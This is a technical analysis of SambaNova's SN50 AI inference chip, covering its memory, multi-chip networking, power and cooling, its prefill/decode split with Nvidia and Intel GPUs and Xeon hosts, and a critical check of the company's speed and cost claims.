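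In its launch post, SambaNova promises swaps "in milliseconds" for models "residing in HBM and SRAM", which are already in fast memory. Swapping in a model from DDR5 takes longer. Prabhakar claimed that the SN40 switched models 15 times as fast as Nvidia's DGX H100 server. At the SN40's speed, copying 70 GB to 16 chips would take 44 milliseconds, enough time for those chips to generate 18 tokens at their theoretical limit. This delay hardly matters for an agent that calls a specialized model every few minutes. But if two large models didn't fit in HBM together and took turns every few tokens, the system would spend most of its time copying.

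### Ten trillion parameters and ten million tokens

In its launch post, SambaNova claims that the SN50 can run models with up to 10 trillion parameters and contexts of up to 10 million tokens. Tom's Hardware's *SambaNova introduces new AI accelerator, partners with Intel to deploy Xeon CPUs* ties the claim to a cluster of 256 chips, the most that can work on one model.

Those 256 chips have 16.4 TB of HBM. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 20 TB at two bytes per parameter, which doesn't fit. At one byte it takes up 10 TB and leaves 6.4 TB for KV caches. At half a byte, in the FP4 format that xpu.pub says the chip can store, it leaves 11.4 TB.

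With the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, a context of 10 million tokens needs 1.64 TB. At one byte per parameter, the cluster could serve three such requests at once. But a model 140 times as large would probably have more layers and perhaps more KV heads. If it had twice as many of each, a single request would need 6.6 TB and would not fit. Many newer models compress their keys and values, which would reduce the memory needed.

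The speed would be acceptable for a mixture-of-experts model. If the model read the same share of its weights per token as GLM-5, about 6 percent, generating each token would mean reading 0.57 TB of weights and 1.64 TB of KV cache. At the 45 percent memory bandwidth utilization (MBU) that SambaNova projects for DeepSeek-R1 on 256 chips, a single request would run at about 96 tokens per second and spend most of its time reading the cache.

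SambaNova may be counting on DDR5 as well. In its launch announcement, it credits the "three-tier memory architecture" as a whole with the 10 trillion parameters. It made a similar claim in 2023, when, according to SiliconANGLE, it said that eight SN40s could run a model with 5 trillion parameters. Eight SN40s have 512 GB of HBM, and such a model takes up 2.5 TB even at half a byte per parameter, so most of it would have had to stay in DDR.

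By that standard, 256 SN50s could also hold the 10-trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, since they have at least 131 TB of DDR5, but they would run it much more slowly. If the model used all its weights for every token, the chips would have to fetch from DDR the 3.6 TB that doesn't fit in HBM each time. At the SN40's DDR speed, this alone would limit them to about 7 tokens per second. SambaNova's own projection for 256 chips uses DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of the claimed maximum.

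## How SN50 chips are joined into racks and clusters

At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1's weights would fill the HBM of ten SN50s and part of an eleventh, and its KV caches would need more memory. Chips that share a model this large must exchange results in every layer for every token, so the model's speed depends heavily on the network between them.

### From eight chips to 256

An SN50 node contains eight chips, each on its own card, and two x86 host processors, according to The Next Platform. Each chip has built-in network ports, seven of which connect it directly to the other seven chips, so data can travel between any two chips in the node without passing through a switch or a third chip. The connections are 800-gigabit Ethernet links, which carry 100 gigabytes per second in each direction.

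Two nodes make up a rack of 16 chips. To reach chips in other nodes, each SN50 has two more 800G ports, which connect to Ethernet switches. The 64-chip example in the Hot Chips talk uses two 64-port switches, and every chip has one link to each switch. That fills every port, so a larger group needs more switches. SambaNova's 256-chip "Scalable Unit" has 21 racks: 16 racks of chips, a spare in case one fails, and four racks of networking equipment.

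SambaNova's product page calls this the minimum configuration for a deployment, but a rack can also work alone. In SambaNova's *SemiAnalysis Benchmarks SambaRack SN50 with Fast Inference on MiniMax M2.7* (2026), one rack runs a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

Engineers call the network inside such a group "scale-up", because it lets many chips work on one model almost like a single larger chip. A slower "scale-out" network connects the groups to each other and to other machines. Each SN50 connects to this network through a 400G network card that uses RoCEv2, a protocol for writing directly into another machine's memory over Ethernet. The scale-out network's traffic includes KV caches sent from GPUs to SN50s in disaggregated inference. Hosts, storage and management use a separate front-end network.

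| Destination | Links per chip | Bandwidth per chip in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| The other seven chips in the node | 7 × 800G | 700 GB/s |
| Other nodes in the same group | 2 × 800G | 200 GB/s |
| Other groups and GPU servers | 1 × 400G | 50 GB/s |

Each SN50 chip has 3.5 times as much bandwidth to its seven neighbors as to all the other nodes combined. Its nine scale-up links together have about half the bandwidth of its HBM.

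SambaNova's account of the talk lists ten 800G ports per chip, with a total bandwidth of 2 TB/s. That total is correct if it counts both directions, since ten ports carry 1 TB/s each way. Seven ports connect the chip to others in its node and two connect it to the switches, but neither SambaNova nor ServeTheHome explains the tenth. It may be a spare or serve some other layout. In the layouts SambaNova describes, each chip can use 1.8 TB/s to communicate with other chips, counting both directions.

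The SN40 could scale up to only 16 chips, and xpu.pub reports that the SN50 has four times the SN40's network bandwidth per chip. The SN50's larger groups use SambaNova's own Ethernet-based protocol.

The Next Platform reports that the network can connect up to 2,048 SN50s, but that at most 256 can work on one model. By comparison, Nvidia's largest Blackwell-generation rack system joins 72 GPUs. SambaNova's talk also included a 512-chip layout that uses both the scale-up and the scale-out network. If the limit of 256 holds, those 512 chips would have to run at least two copies of a model. This would let them serve more users but wouldn't make any single answer faster.

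### What tensor parallelism sends

In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every large matrix. Suppose eight SN50s run Llama 3.3 70B, which represents a token as 8,192 numbers. After certain multiplications, each chip has a partial sum for all 8,192 numbers, and the true result is the total of the eight versions. The chips can compute it in two steps:

1. Each chip takes charge of 1,024 of the numbers. The others send it their versions of those numbers, and it adds them up. This is a reduce-scatter.
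2. Each chip sends its 1,024 finished numbers to all the others, so that every chip has the complete result. This is an all-gather.

Together, the two steps are called an all-reduce. Direct links between all eight chips help a lot because every chip can send to its seven neighbors at the same time. In a ring, where each chip can only pass data to the next one, the usual method would take 14 steps.

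The standard way to split a model needs two all-reduces per layer, or 160 per token for this model's 80 layers. At 400 tokens per second for one user, the chips have to complete an all-reduce about every 16 microseconds, along with the computation in between. At two bytes per number, each chip sends each neighbor only 2 KB per step, which takes 0.02 microseconds at the link's full speed. For a single request, the delay before data arrives therefore matters much more than the link's bandwidth, but SambaNova's account of the talk doesn't give the delay.

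In prefill, by contrast, a prompt of 8,192 tokens makes every exchange 8,192 times larger than for a single token. The 160 all-reduces would then keep the links inside the node busy for about 54 milliseconds, while the multiplications would take about 45 milliseconds at peak FP8 speed. If the chips alternated between computing and communicating, they would spend more than half their time communicating, but doing both at once would avoid most of that delay.

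SambaNova tested this overlap on actual SN50s by splitting a large matrix multiplication across 8, 16 and 32 chips. The chips reached at least 70 percent of their peak arithmetic speed in every case, and on 32 chips the communication overlapped completely with the computation. Since 32 chips occupy four nodes, the test also included the slower links through the switches.

The result is good, but it is for a single operation, and SambaNova points out that it isn't the performance of a full model. It is also more relevant to prefill than to decode. Large matrices make it easier to overlap computation with communication, because the arithmetic grows faster than the data to exchange, and SambaNova doesn't give the size of the matrices it used. In decode with few users, the arithmetic units are mostly idle, and the difficulty is completing thousands of small exchanges per second without interrupting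 the flow of weights from memory.

In published tests on a single rack, MiniMax M2.7 ran at about 800 tokens per second for one user when all 16 chips shared the work on each token. In another setup, SambaNova split the rack into two groups of eight chips, each with its own copy of the model (data parallelism). Each user then got about 400 tokens per second, but the rack could serve more users at once.

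### What expert parallelism sends

In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator can also place whole experts on different chips. Most layers of DeepSeek-R1 have 256 experts to choose from, and a small network called the router picks eight of them for each token. If 64 chips share a layer's experts equally, each chip holds four. The system has to send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts (dispatch), then bring the results back and add them up (combine).

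This is awkward for a dataflow chip. The compiler normally plans every route before the model runs, but here the destinations depend on the router and change with every batch. SambaNova supports two ways to handle dispatch:

- With all-to-all, the chips wait for the router's choices, sort the tokens by destination and send each one only where it needs to go. This sends no unnecessary data, but the traffic is uneven, since some experts are more popular than others.
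- With broadcast-and-filter, every token goes to all the chips, and the compute units of the receiving chips discard those that their experts don't need. The traffic is even, and it can start while the router is still working, but there is more of it.

In both methods, tokens go directly from one chip's SRAM to another's. Broadcasting can increase traffic a lot, though ServeTheHome describes the increase as "a bit". In the 64-chip example, a token needs to reach at most eight chips, so sending it to all 64 takes about eight times as much data.

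For decode, this may still be a good trade. DeepSeek-R1 represents each token as 7,168 numbers, or about 7 KB at one byte each. With 20 requests in the batch, the tokens total 143 KB, which a chip can receive in less than a microsecond, even through its two links to the switches. Starting early could easily save more time than that. In prefill, with thousands of tokens at once, the extra traffic would matter much more, and all-to-all looks like the better choice.

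SambaNova reports that in a configuration with 64 chips, more than 70 percent of the memory bandwidth went into loading experts. ServeTheHome, covering the same talk, reports close to 80 percent. Neither figure is the MBU of a complete model, which also has to do attention, routing and communication. SambaNova labels the matrix test as a measurement on the chip, but doesn't label the expert-loading result that way.

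### The projections for DeepSeek-R1

For whole models on 64 or more chips, the Hot Chips talk offered projections. SambaNova modeled DeepSeek-R1 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The first three columns of this table are SambaNova's, and the other two follow from them and The Next Platform's figure of 1.84 TB/s of memory bandwidth per chip:

| SN50s | Tokens per second for each user | MBU | Useful bandwidth | Data read per step |
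|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 51% | 60 TB/s | 300 GB |
| 128 | 300 | 44% | 104 TB/s | 345 GB |
| 256 | 500 | 45% | 212 TB/s | 424 GB |

The combined peak bandwidth of 64 chips is 118 TB/s, and 51 percent of that is 60 TB/s. If each user gets one new token per step, 200 tokens per second means 200 steps per second, so the chips read 300 GB of weights and KV cache in each step.

A single token needs far less data, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters per token. That is 37 GB at one byte per parameter, and the compressed KV cache of a conversation this long adds less than 1 GB. With 60 TB/s of useful bandwidth, a single user would get about 1,600 tokens per second. The projected speed is an eighth of that, which suggests each step serves many users, whose tokens need different experts.

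The number of users can be estimated roughly by assuming that every token chooses its experts evenly and independently of the others. A batch of about 17 requests would then make the chips read 300 GB per step. Speculative decoding would change this estimate, and so would counting the duplicate weights stored on several nodes.

An older result also suggests that the projection assumes many users. In February 2025, SambaNova announced that DeepSeek-R1 was running on its SN40L chips at 198 tokens per second per user. It used only 16 chips, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia rival claims DeepSeek world record as it delivers industry-first performance* (2025). With 64 newer chips, a single user could probably get a higher speed, so the projection's 200 tokens per second is best read as the speed at a chosen level of load rather than the maximum.

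From 64 to 256 chips, the speed for each user rises 2.5 times. If the amount of data per step stayed the same, it would rise 3.5 times, even after the drop in MBU, so some of the added bandwidth apparently goes to additional users. By the same rough estimate, the batch grows from 17 requests to 29, and total output per chip stays at about 50 tokens per second. If this is right, larger groups would give each user faster answers with almost no loss of output per chip, which SambaNova's sales pitch depends on. But SambaNova didn't state the batch sizes, and the calculation assumes that the company's model of the network is accurate.

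According to ServeTheHome, SambaNova also showed a GPU system whose useful bandwidth leveled off at around 30 TB/s, while 512 SN50s would exceed 350 TB/s. Part of this difference comes from the number of chips, since total useful bandwidth keeps growing with each added copy of a model.

In July 2026, SambaNova announced in *SN50 Runs the Fastest MiniMax Speeds in the World* that it would show the SN50 scaling from 16 to 128 chips "over the coming months". In its September account of the talk, SambaNova still described the DeepSeek-R1 figures as "modeled operating points, not measured production results".

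### Power and cooling

A rack of 16 SN50s draws up to 30 kW, according to The Next Platform, though SambaNova usually quotes an average of 20 kW. A data center that can't supply or cool more than 20 kW per rack can't handle the peaks, so the operator can cap the power at 15 to 20 kW. SambaNova says this will "marginally reduce performance" but gives no numbers. The claim is plausible for decode, where a slower clock has little effect as long as the memory keeps its speed, but prefill should slow down more.

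At this power, fans can cool the rack with room air. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, draws up to 120 kW and needs liquid cooling, with pipes to every server and equipment to carry the heat out of the building. Many existing data centers lack both the pipes and the power for this. In Fierce Network's *SambaNova targets AI inference boom with chips built for existing data centers*, Abhi Ingle, SambaNova's chief product and strategy officer, presents not having to retrofit the data center as a main selling point.

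A new building is a slow alternative. SambaNova's *Solving the AI Data Center Power Crisis Without New Construction* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that getting from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer takes about three years in the United States. Old buildings also stay in use for a long time. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 27 percent of the operators surveyed worked in data centers more than 15 years old.

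The same survey shows that 20 kW is still a lot for most of these sites. The typical rack drew just over 11 kW on average, and only 7.8 kW without the few sites whose typical racks exceed 30 kW. In 76 percent of the data centers, no rack reached 30 kW. These figures describe the racks that operators had installed, and some sites could probably support denser ones. SambaNova calls the SN50 a "true drop-in solution" in a post that puts the design limit of most enterprise racks at 5 to 8 kW. Many buyers would have to bring more power to a few racks and leave space around them empty. The 16 racks of chips in a full Scalable Unit draw 320 kW on average, about as much as 41 racks of 7.8 kW.

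Air cooling alone doesn't make the SN50 efficient. Its rack uses twice as much power on average as the SN40 rack, which also has 16 chips and averages 10 kW, but has only about 15 percent more memory bandwidth. A useful measure for decode is bandwidth per kilowatt. An SN50 rack has 29 TB/s, or about 1.5 TB/s per kilowatt at its average power. The 72 GPUs of the GB200 NVL72 have 576 TB/s, or 4.8 TB/s per kilowatt even at maximum power. To move as much useful data per kilowatt, the SN50 needs an MBU more than three times as high.

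Buyers who can't install liquid cooling can also use air-cooled GPUs. SambaNova notes in its post that Nvidia's DGX H100 server, with eight GPUs, uses 10.2 kW and fits easily into most existing data centers. Two of these servers draw about as much power as an SN50 rack. Together they have about 54 TB/s of memory bandwidth (3.35 TB/s per GPU), 1.8 times as much as the rack, and they also have more HBM. In an air-cooled data center, the SN50's advantage has to come from using its bandwidth better and from linking far more than eight chips closely enough to work on one model.

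## How work is divided between GPUs, SN50 chips and Intel processors

On 8 April 2026, Intel and SambaNova published a joint design for inference in which GPUs do the prefill and SN50 chips do the decode. Intel's Xeon 6 processors serve as hosts, which start and coordinate the other chips, and as what SambaNova calls "action" processors, which run the tools that an agent calls, such as a compiler. SambaNova also signed an agreement to make Xeon 6 the standard host for its chips. Intel (2026) expected the system to be available to businesses, cloud platforms and national AI programs in the second half of 2026.

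The design leaves the choice of GPU open. Other AI accelerators could also do the prefill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and SambaNova team up on heterogenous AI inference platform*. ABI Research, a technology analyst firm, adds that SambaNova's chips can handle the complete inference process, so a buyer could do without GPUs.

In February, Kevork Kechichian, who heads Intel's data center business, recommended the partnership to "organizations looking for GPU alternatives", and *Intel Bets on Agentic AI Economics with SambaNova Partnership* (Burke, 2026) described the planned systems as "CPU-centric". But SambaNova's announcement that month already listed Intel GPUs among the parts of the planned joint data centers. By April, the companies were instead criticizing "GPU-only" systems, and their design gave GPUs a fixed role.

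### One request from a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, using Llama 3.3 70B at one byte per number. The agent itself is an ordinary program that runs on a Xeon. It puts its instructions, the bug report and the relevant source files into a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and then:

1. Software on the host processors picks a group of GPUs with free capacity and checks whether the system has already stored a KV cache for the beginning of this prompt.
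2. The GPUs process the 10,000 tokens and produce the keys and values for all of them.
3. The GPUs send this KV cache over the network to the HBM of the SN50s.
4. The SN50s write an answer of 300 tokens, which contains a code change and a request to run the project's tests.
5. A Xeon compiles the changed code and runs the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where faulty code can't do any damage.
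6. The agent adds the test output, 700 tokens long, to the conversation and calls the model again.

The table gives the shortest possible time for each step on the hardware SambaNova demonstrated in July, which consisted of four Nvidia H200 GPUs and a rack of 16 SN50s. It assumes peak arithmetic speed (about 2,000 TFLOPS at FP8 for an H200), peak memory bandwidth and no speculative decoding, so real times are longer.

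| Step | Amount of work | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill on four H200s | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations | 190 ms |
| Transfer over one 400G link | 1.6 GB | 33 ms |
| Decode on 16 SN50s | 300 readings of 72 GB | 730 ms |
| Build and tests on a Xeon | depends on the project | often seconds or minutes |

In the second call, the model has to process only the 700 new tokens, but attention compares each of them with all 10,300 earlier ones, so whichever chips do this prefill need the earlier keys and values. The GPUs may have kept a copy for the original prompt, but only the SN50s have the keys and values for the answer they generated. Either the SN50s send those to the GPUs, or the GPUs recompute them.

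The SN50s could also process the new tokens themselves. An SN50 can apply a weight to about 870 tokens in the time it takes to fetch that weight, so 700 new tokens need hardly more time for memory and arithmetic than one. Exchanging partial results between the chips would add a few milliseconds. *Prefill decode disaggregation*, a chapter in the software company Modular's inference handbook, reports that prefill on the decode machine is often faster when the prompt is short or when that machine already has most of it cached.

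In posts about its demonstrations, SambaNova recommends prompt caching but doesn't specify which chips process the new text on later turns. The choice of chip would affect how many GPUs a buyer needs. In the recorded coding sessions from SemiAnalysis, a perfect cache would leave only about 1,100 new tokens to process in the median call. If the SN50s processed the new text in calls like that, a buyer would need GPUs mainly for the first prompt of a session and for large new files.

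### Sending the KV cache

The transfer time in the table follows from the size of the cache. At 163,840 bytes per token, 10,000 tokens take up 1.64 GB, and a 400G link carries 50 GB per second:

1.64 GB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 33 milliseconds

The transfer delays the start of the answer but doesn't slow the tokens after the first. The SN50s could generate about 13 tokens in the time it takes. The transfer would take twice as long with two bytes per number, and a third of a second with a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

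vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* warns that a transfer of several gigabytes can become a new bottleneck and cancel out the benefit of separate machines. In SambaNova's case the links look fast enough. With one 400G card per SN50, a rack of 16 can receive 800 GB/s. If the GPUs could send at that rate and each SN50 received an equal share, the 1.64 GB would arrive in 2 milliseconds. Even a single link could carry 30 such caches per second. The GPUs could also start sending early, since the keys and values of one layer are final before the next layer begins.

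The software is probably the harder part. The GPUs and SN50s need a common number format and a common way of dividing the cache among chips, although they divide the model differently. SambaNova's *Understanding Disaggregated Inference* (2026) claims that the company's handoff "adds only minimal latency" but gives no figure. It also concedes that, without good scheduling, the overhead of moving requests between systems can offset the gains.

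### The case for separate machines

SambaNova usually justifies the split by the different demands of prefill and decode, but those demands don't quite explain the choice of chips. A rack of 16 SN50s has a peak FP8 speed of about 51,000 TFLOPS, more than six times that of four H200s. In theory, it could do the 10,000-token prefill in 30 milliseconds, less time than it takes to receive the cache over one link. Even if communication between the chips doubled that to 60 milliseconds, an idle rack would produce its first token sooner without the GPUs.

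The better argument for using separate machines is that when the rack is busy, SN50s processing a new prompt generate tokens for other users more slowly or not at all. At 400 tokens per second, a 60-millisecond pause means 24 fewer tokens for every other user. If ten new prompts of this length arrived each second, prefill would take up 60 percent of the rack's time. Operators can shorten the pauses by splitting long prompts, but the total work stays the same. If GPUs handle prefill, the SN50s can decode without interruption, and operators can add GPUs when prompts get longer or SN50s when answers get longer.

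This reasoning applies to GPUs as well, and SambaNova acknowledges that most disaggregated inference so far has used GPUs for both phases. Finn, a founder of the inference company Doubleword, traces the idea to two research systems, DistServe and Splitwise. Leaving aside many implementation difficulties, Finn argues in *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* that an operator with enough load should always separate the phases. Modular measured performance drops of 20 to 30 percent when the workload was too small or the GPUs weren't tuned for the split.

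Using different chips for prefill and decode makes a system less flexible than an all-GPU one. If prompts suddenly become longer and answers shorter, the operator of an all-GPU system can reassign some machines from decode to prefill. An operator with H200s and SN50s can do this only by giving one type of chip work intended for the other.

A faster decode chip helps more when decode takes up more of the total time. In SambaNova's six configurations, decode took 75 to 97 percent of the time, but the company doesn't explain how it chose them. It describes only the one with the highest share, which used DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia's B300 GPU with half a byte per weight, a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, an answer of about 1,000 tokens and a single active request.

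With more users, batching lowers decode's share because it helps decode much more than prefill. Prompt caching raises decode's share by removing much of the prefill. So a 97 percent share for decode isn't typical of a busy service, but a large share is believable.

The difference between the two ends of the range is considerable. This is how much faster the whole request would become if only decode sped up:

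| Speedup of decode | If decode takes 75% of the time | If decode takes 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 times | 2.5 times | 4.5 times |
| No limit | 4 times | 33 times |

In the 75 percent case, if decode ran five times faster, prefill would take more than 60 percent of the remaining time. The GPUs would then be the bottleneck, and a buyer who had saved money on them might regret it. These figures also leave out the time tools take to run. If an agent waits 30 seconds for a build after every answer, cutting the answer time from two seconds to one makes little difference to the total.

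### From Nvidia's GPUs to Intel's

The companies showed three versions of the system in 2026, each with a different GPU.

| Event | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Computex, June | Nvidia B200 | SN40 |
| RAISE Summit, July | Four Nvidia H200s | 16 SN50s |
| Supercomputing 2026, November | Intel D-Series | SN50 |

The Computex version used the older SN40 because the SN50 wasn't due until the second half of the year. Intel said Xeon 6 processors coordinated the system. According to SambaNova's *The First Disaggregated Inference Demo for AI Agents Is Live* (2026), the system was already running in a data center of Vector Core Compute, a new cloud company formed by the investment firms Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital. Together.ai, which sells access to AI models, was the first commercial customer. SambaNova reported twice the speed of a system with only B200 GPUs and said the testing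 firm Artificial Analysis had verified this.

In July, SambaNova replaced both chips, using the SN50 for decode and the H200, an older GPU than the B200, for prefill. SambaNova promoted the older GPU as a selling point because many cloud companies already own H200s and could keep using them. AI Infra Summit (2026) described this as a way to "breathe new life" into aging GPUs. The system ran on vLLM, which many of these companies also already use, and reached up to 850 tokens per second with short prompts.

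This is much easier to sell than a replacement for the GPUs, because customers don't have to write off the ones they already bought. It also makes SambaNova's product an add-on to Nvidia's. The racks that Supermicro plans to sell with SN50s also use Nvidia GPUs for prefill, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026). Nvidia has since chosen a similar partner, Cerebras. On 1 December it announced a system in which its GB300 GPUs do the prefill and Cerebras chips do the decode, Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports.

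SambaNova introduced the version without Nvidia on 16 November in a post called "The Air-Cooled Token Factory: Intel GPU D-Series + SambaRack SN50". The companies demonstrated the combination that week at Supercomputing 2026, a conference in Chicago. According to *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026), Intel's GPUs did the prefill and passed the work to SN50s over standard Ethernet, with open software on both sides. Both machines were air-cooled. The combination is intended for businesses, smaller cloud companies and national AI projects that want more capacity in their existing data centers.

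The GPU was known as Crescent Island until Intel gave it its current name in October. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* lists a peak of 1,300 TFLOPS at FP8, 1.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a 350-watt power limit and up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in laptops and phones. In November, Intel showed a version of the first model, the D270, with 160 GB of memory.

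In an interview at the conference, Anton McGonnell, a SambaNova vice president, praised Intel for leaving HBM out of the chip, "which isn't needed for prefill because it's a compute-bound problem". Anthony (2026) also quotes him in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* as saying that the chip has "much, much better cost performance" in prefill.

The argument about HBM is sound. At FP8, the D270 can apply a weight to about 430 tokens in the time it takes to fetch that weight, so any longer prompt keeps its arithmetic units busy. The large memory also helps, because Llama 3.3 70B fits on one card at one byte per parameter, leaving 90 GB for KV caches, and the card doesn't have to exchange partial results with others.

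But one D270 isn't fast. At its peak speed, it would need 1.2 seconds for the 10,000-token prompt, and it would take about six of them to match the four H200s. It also has less compute and slightly less memory bandwidth than the SN50 it is supposed to relieve:

| | Intel D270 | SN50 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 compute | 1,300 TFLOPS | 3,200 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | about 1.84 TB/s |
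| Memory next to the chip | 160 GB of LPDDR5X | 64 GB of HBM2E |
| FP8 compute per kilowatt | 3,700 TFLOPS (card alone) | 2,600 TFLOPS (average for a rack) |

The D270's advantage in compute per kilowatt would shrink if the comparison included the power its server uses. The main remaining reason to do prefill on the Intel GPU is price, but McGonnell gave no price or benchmark to support the claim about cost. Neither Anthony's report nor Intel's conference page gives a speed for the combined system.

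Intel published benchmarks of the D270 that week, but for other kinds of work. *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000* (Killian, 2026) reports that the D270 was 1.9 to 5.9 times as fast as the Nvidia card at pricing stock options, and that Intel also tested it on seismic data. Killian attributes the lead partly to the D270's larger memory and partly to its full speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's card handles slowly. Language models use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so these results are very weak evidence of how well the D270 would handle prefill.

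It is also unclear when customers can buy the GPU. In mid-October, Intel was sending engineering samples to server makers, cloud companies and software developers, according to ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026). Martin (2026), in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*, still called it "upcoming". Intel's conference page promotes the D-Series but gives no sale date. The joint system was due in the second half of 2026 and can meet that date with Nvidia GPUs, but a version that customers can order with Intel's own GPU may well come later.

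### What Intel gets out of it

The April design guaranteed Intel only the sale of processors. An SN50 node has two host processors for its eight chips, so a full group of 256 chips needs 64 processors. These sales would be a small business for a company of Intel's size unless SambaNova sells a great many racks.

The action processors could add more, because their number depends on how many agents run tools at once, not on the number of SN50s. Ivan Burazin, chief executive of Daytona, which provides sandboxes for agents, reports in SambaNova's April announcement a growing need for machines to compile and run the code agents write. But these processors don't have to be in the same rack as the model, and a customer could use servers it already has or another maker's processors.

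The GPUs could be a larger source of sales. If an operator kept July's ratio of one H200 for every four SN50s, a group of 256 SN50s would need 64 H200s, or about 100 D270s for the same peak compute. That ratio comes from a single demonstration and could be quite different in practice, but the potential sales explain why Intel would want its own GPU in the system. In the June and July versions, Intel would have sold a few processors with each system and Nvidia would have sold the GPUs. In the November version, Intel supplies everything except the decode chips.

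TechInsights' *It Takes Two to Samba* (2026) calls the partnership a key effort by Intel to regain its position in AI chips. It lets Intel compete without matching Nvidia's best GPUs, because the D270 only has to be good at prefill. SambaNova's chip handles decode, for which the D270's memory is too slow. But the design works with any GPU, so Intel still has to compete for prefill on price and speed against H200s that many customers have already bought.

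### Is Xeon better for agents than Arm?

Intel and SambaNova also argue that agents run better on Xeons than on processors based on Arm designs. Nvidia uses its own Arm-based processors in its large rack systems, so this is partly an argument against buying those systems. They base this claim on compatibility and two measurements.

Xeons use x86, the instruction set that Intel's processors share with AMD's. Kechichian says that "the data center software ecosystem is built on x86". This is an advantage for customers whose agents work on existing code. The agents may need old tools or libraries that exist only for x86, and if the company's servers are x86 machines, it makes sense to test the code on one. x86 compatibility matters less for software that developers already compile for other instruction sets too, which includes much of the common open-source software. It also gives customers no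 reason to choose Xeons over AMD's processors, which run the same programs.

The first of SambaNova's own measurements is that Xeon 6 compiles code with LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, more than 50 percent faster than Arm-based server processors. Coding agents compile code constantly. If this means 1.5 times the speed, a 30-second build would take 20 seconds, saving the agent far more time than it spends waiting for a 300-token answer from the SN50s.

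The second figure is for vector databases, which agents use to find passages of text by meaning. SambaNova says Xeon 6 leads by up to 70 percent over "available x86-based competition", which in practice means AMD. The figure doesn't measure Xeon 6 against Arm processors, although SambaNova cites it right next to the compiler result.

In its announcement, SambaNova doesn't identify the competing processors in either test or give core counts, power use or prices. Compiling a large project can keep many cores busy, so a Xeon with more cores could be faster without being better per core, per watt or per dollar. The evidence that Xeon is faster than Arm for agents consists of one compiler benchmark run by SambaNova, which had just agreed to put Xeons in all its systems.

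## The speed and cost claims, and what tests measured

SambaNova's two main claims at the launch of the SN50 were that its top speed is five times that of competing chips and that it runs AI agents at a cost three times lower than that of GPUs. SambaNova explains both in footnotes to its press release, and the only competing chip in those footnotes is Nvidia's B200. They leave out the specialized inference chips from Cerebras and Groq, which compete with the SN50 most directly on speed.

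### What "five times faster" compares

The speed claim is for Llama 3.3 70B at one byte per number (FP8), with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens and an answer of the same length. The B200's top speed is 184 tokens per second for each user, and the SN50's is 895, or 4.9 times as fast. These figures don't measure how many users a system can serve at those speeds, or at what cost.

SambaNova labels both figures with the name of InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, but SemiAnalysis had measured only the B200. The Next Platform describes the SN50's results as SambaNova's model of how the chip would run the benchmark, and a SambaNova spokesperson told CRN that the company's claims were "based on internal benchmarking". The 895 figure therefore comes from SambaNova, but it is unclear whether the company measured it on a working chip or calculated it. Tom's Hardware reported that SambaNova "cites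 results from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark", which could lead readers to believe that SemiAnalysis had tested both chips.

The comparison runs both chips in FP8, but the B200 can go faster with Nvidia's four-bit NVFP4 format. Nvidia reports 10,000 tokens per second per GPU in that format on the same model, at 50 tokens per second for each user. Smaller weights would also speed up decode on the SN50, since it would have less to read. But the SN50 does four-bit arithmetic no faster than FP8, so the B200 would gain more wherever arithmetic is the limit. This difference doesn't matter to customers who insist on FP8 for accuracy.

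The GPU results also keep changing. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published eight days before the SN50's launch, found that software updates alone had doubled the B200's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 at some speeds since October. A comparison from February reflects performance only at that time, and customers couldn't buy the SN50 until later in the year.

### Could the SN50 reach 895 tokens per second?

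The bandwidth limit provides a simple check. For every pass through the model, the chips must read 70 GB of weights and, in a conversation this short, about 0.25 GB of KV cache. Without speculative decoding, each pass yields one token, so the speed requires

895 × 70.25 GB ≈ 63 TB/s

A rack of 16 SN50s has about 29 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which limits it to about 420 tokens per second for one user. SambaNova must therefore have used or assumed more than one rack, speculative decoding, or both. It doesn't say which in the footnote, and The Next Platform wrote at the time that the size of the SN50 system was unclear.

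This table shows how many tokens each pass would have to yield on average to reach 895 tokens per second. A value of 1 or less means the system could reach that speed without speculative decoding.

| SN50s | At 100% MBU | At 80% MBU | At 50% MBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

So 64 chips could reach the speed without any guessing if they effectively used 53 percent of their bandwidth, close to the 51 percent SambaNova projects for DeepSeek-R1 on the same number of chips. The network would be the harder part, because Llama 3.3 70B needs 160 all-reduces per token. The chips would have to complete one all-reduce, plus the computation before the next, about every 7 microseconds, and many of the messages would have to pass through switches.

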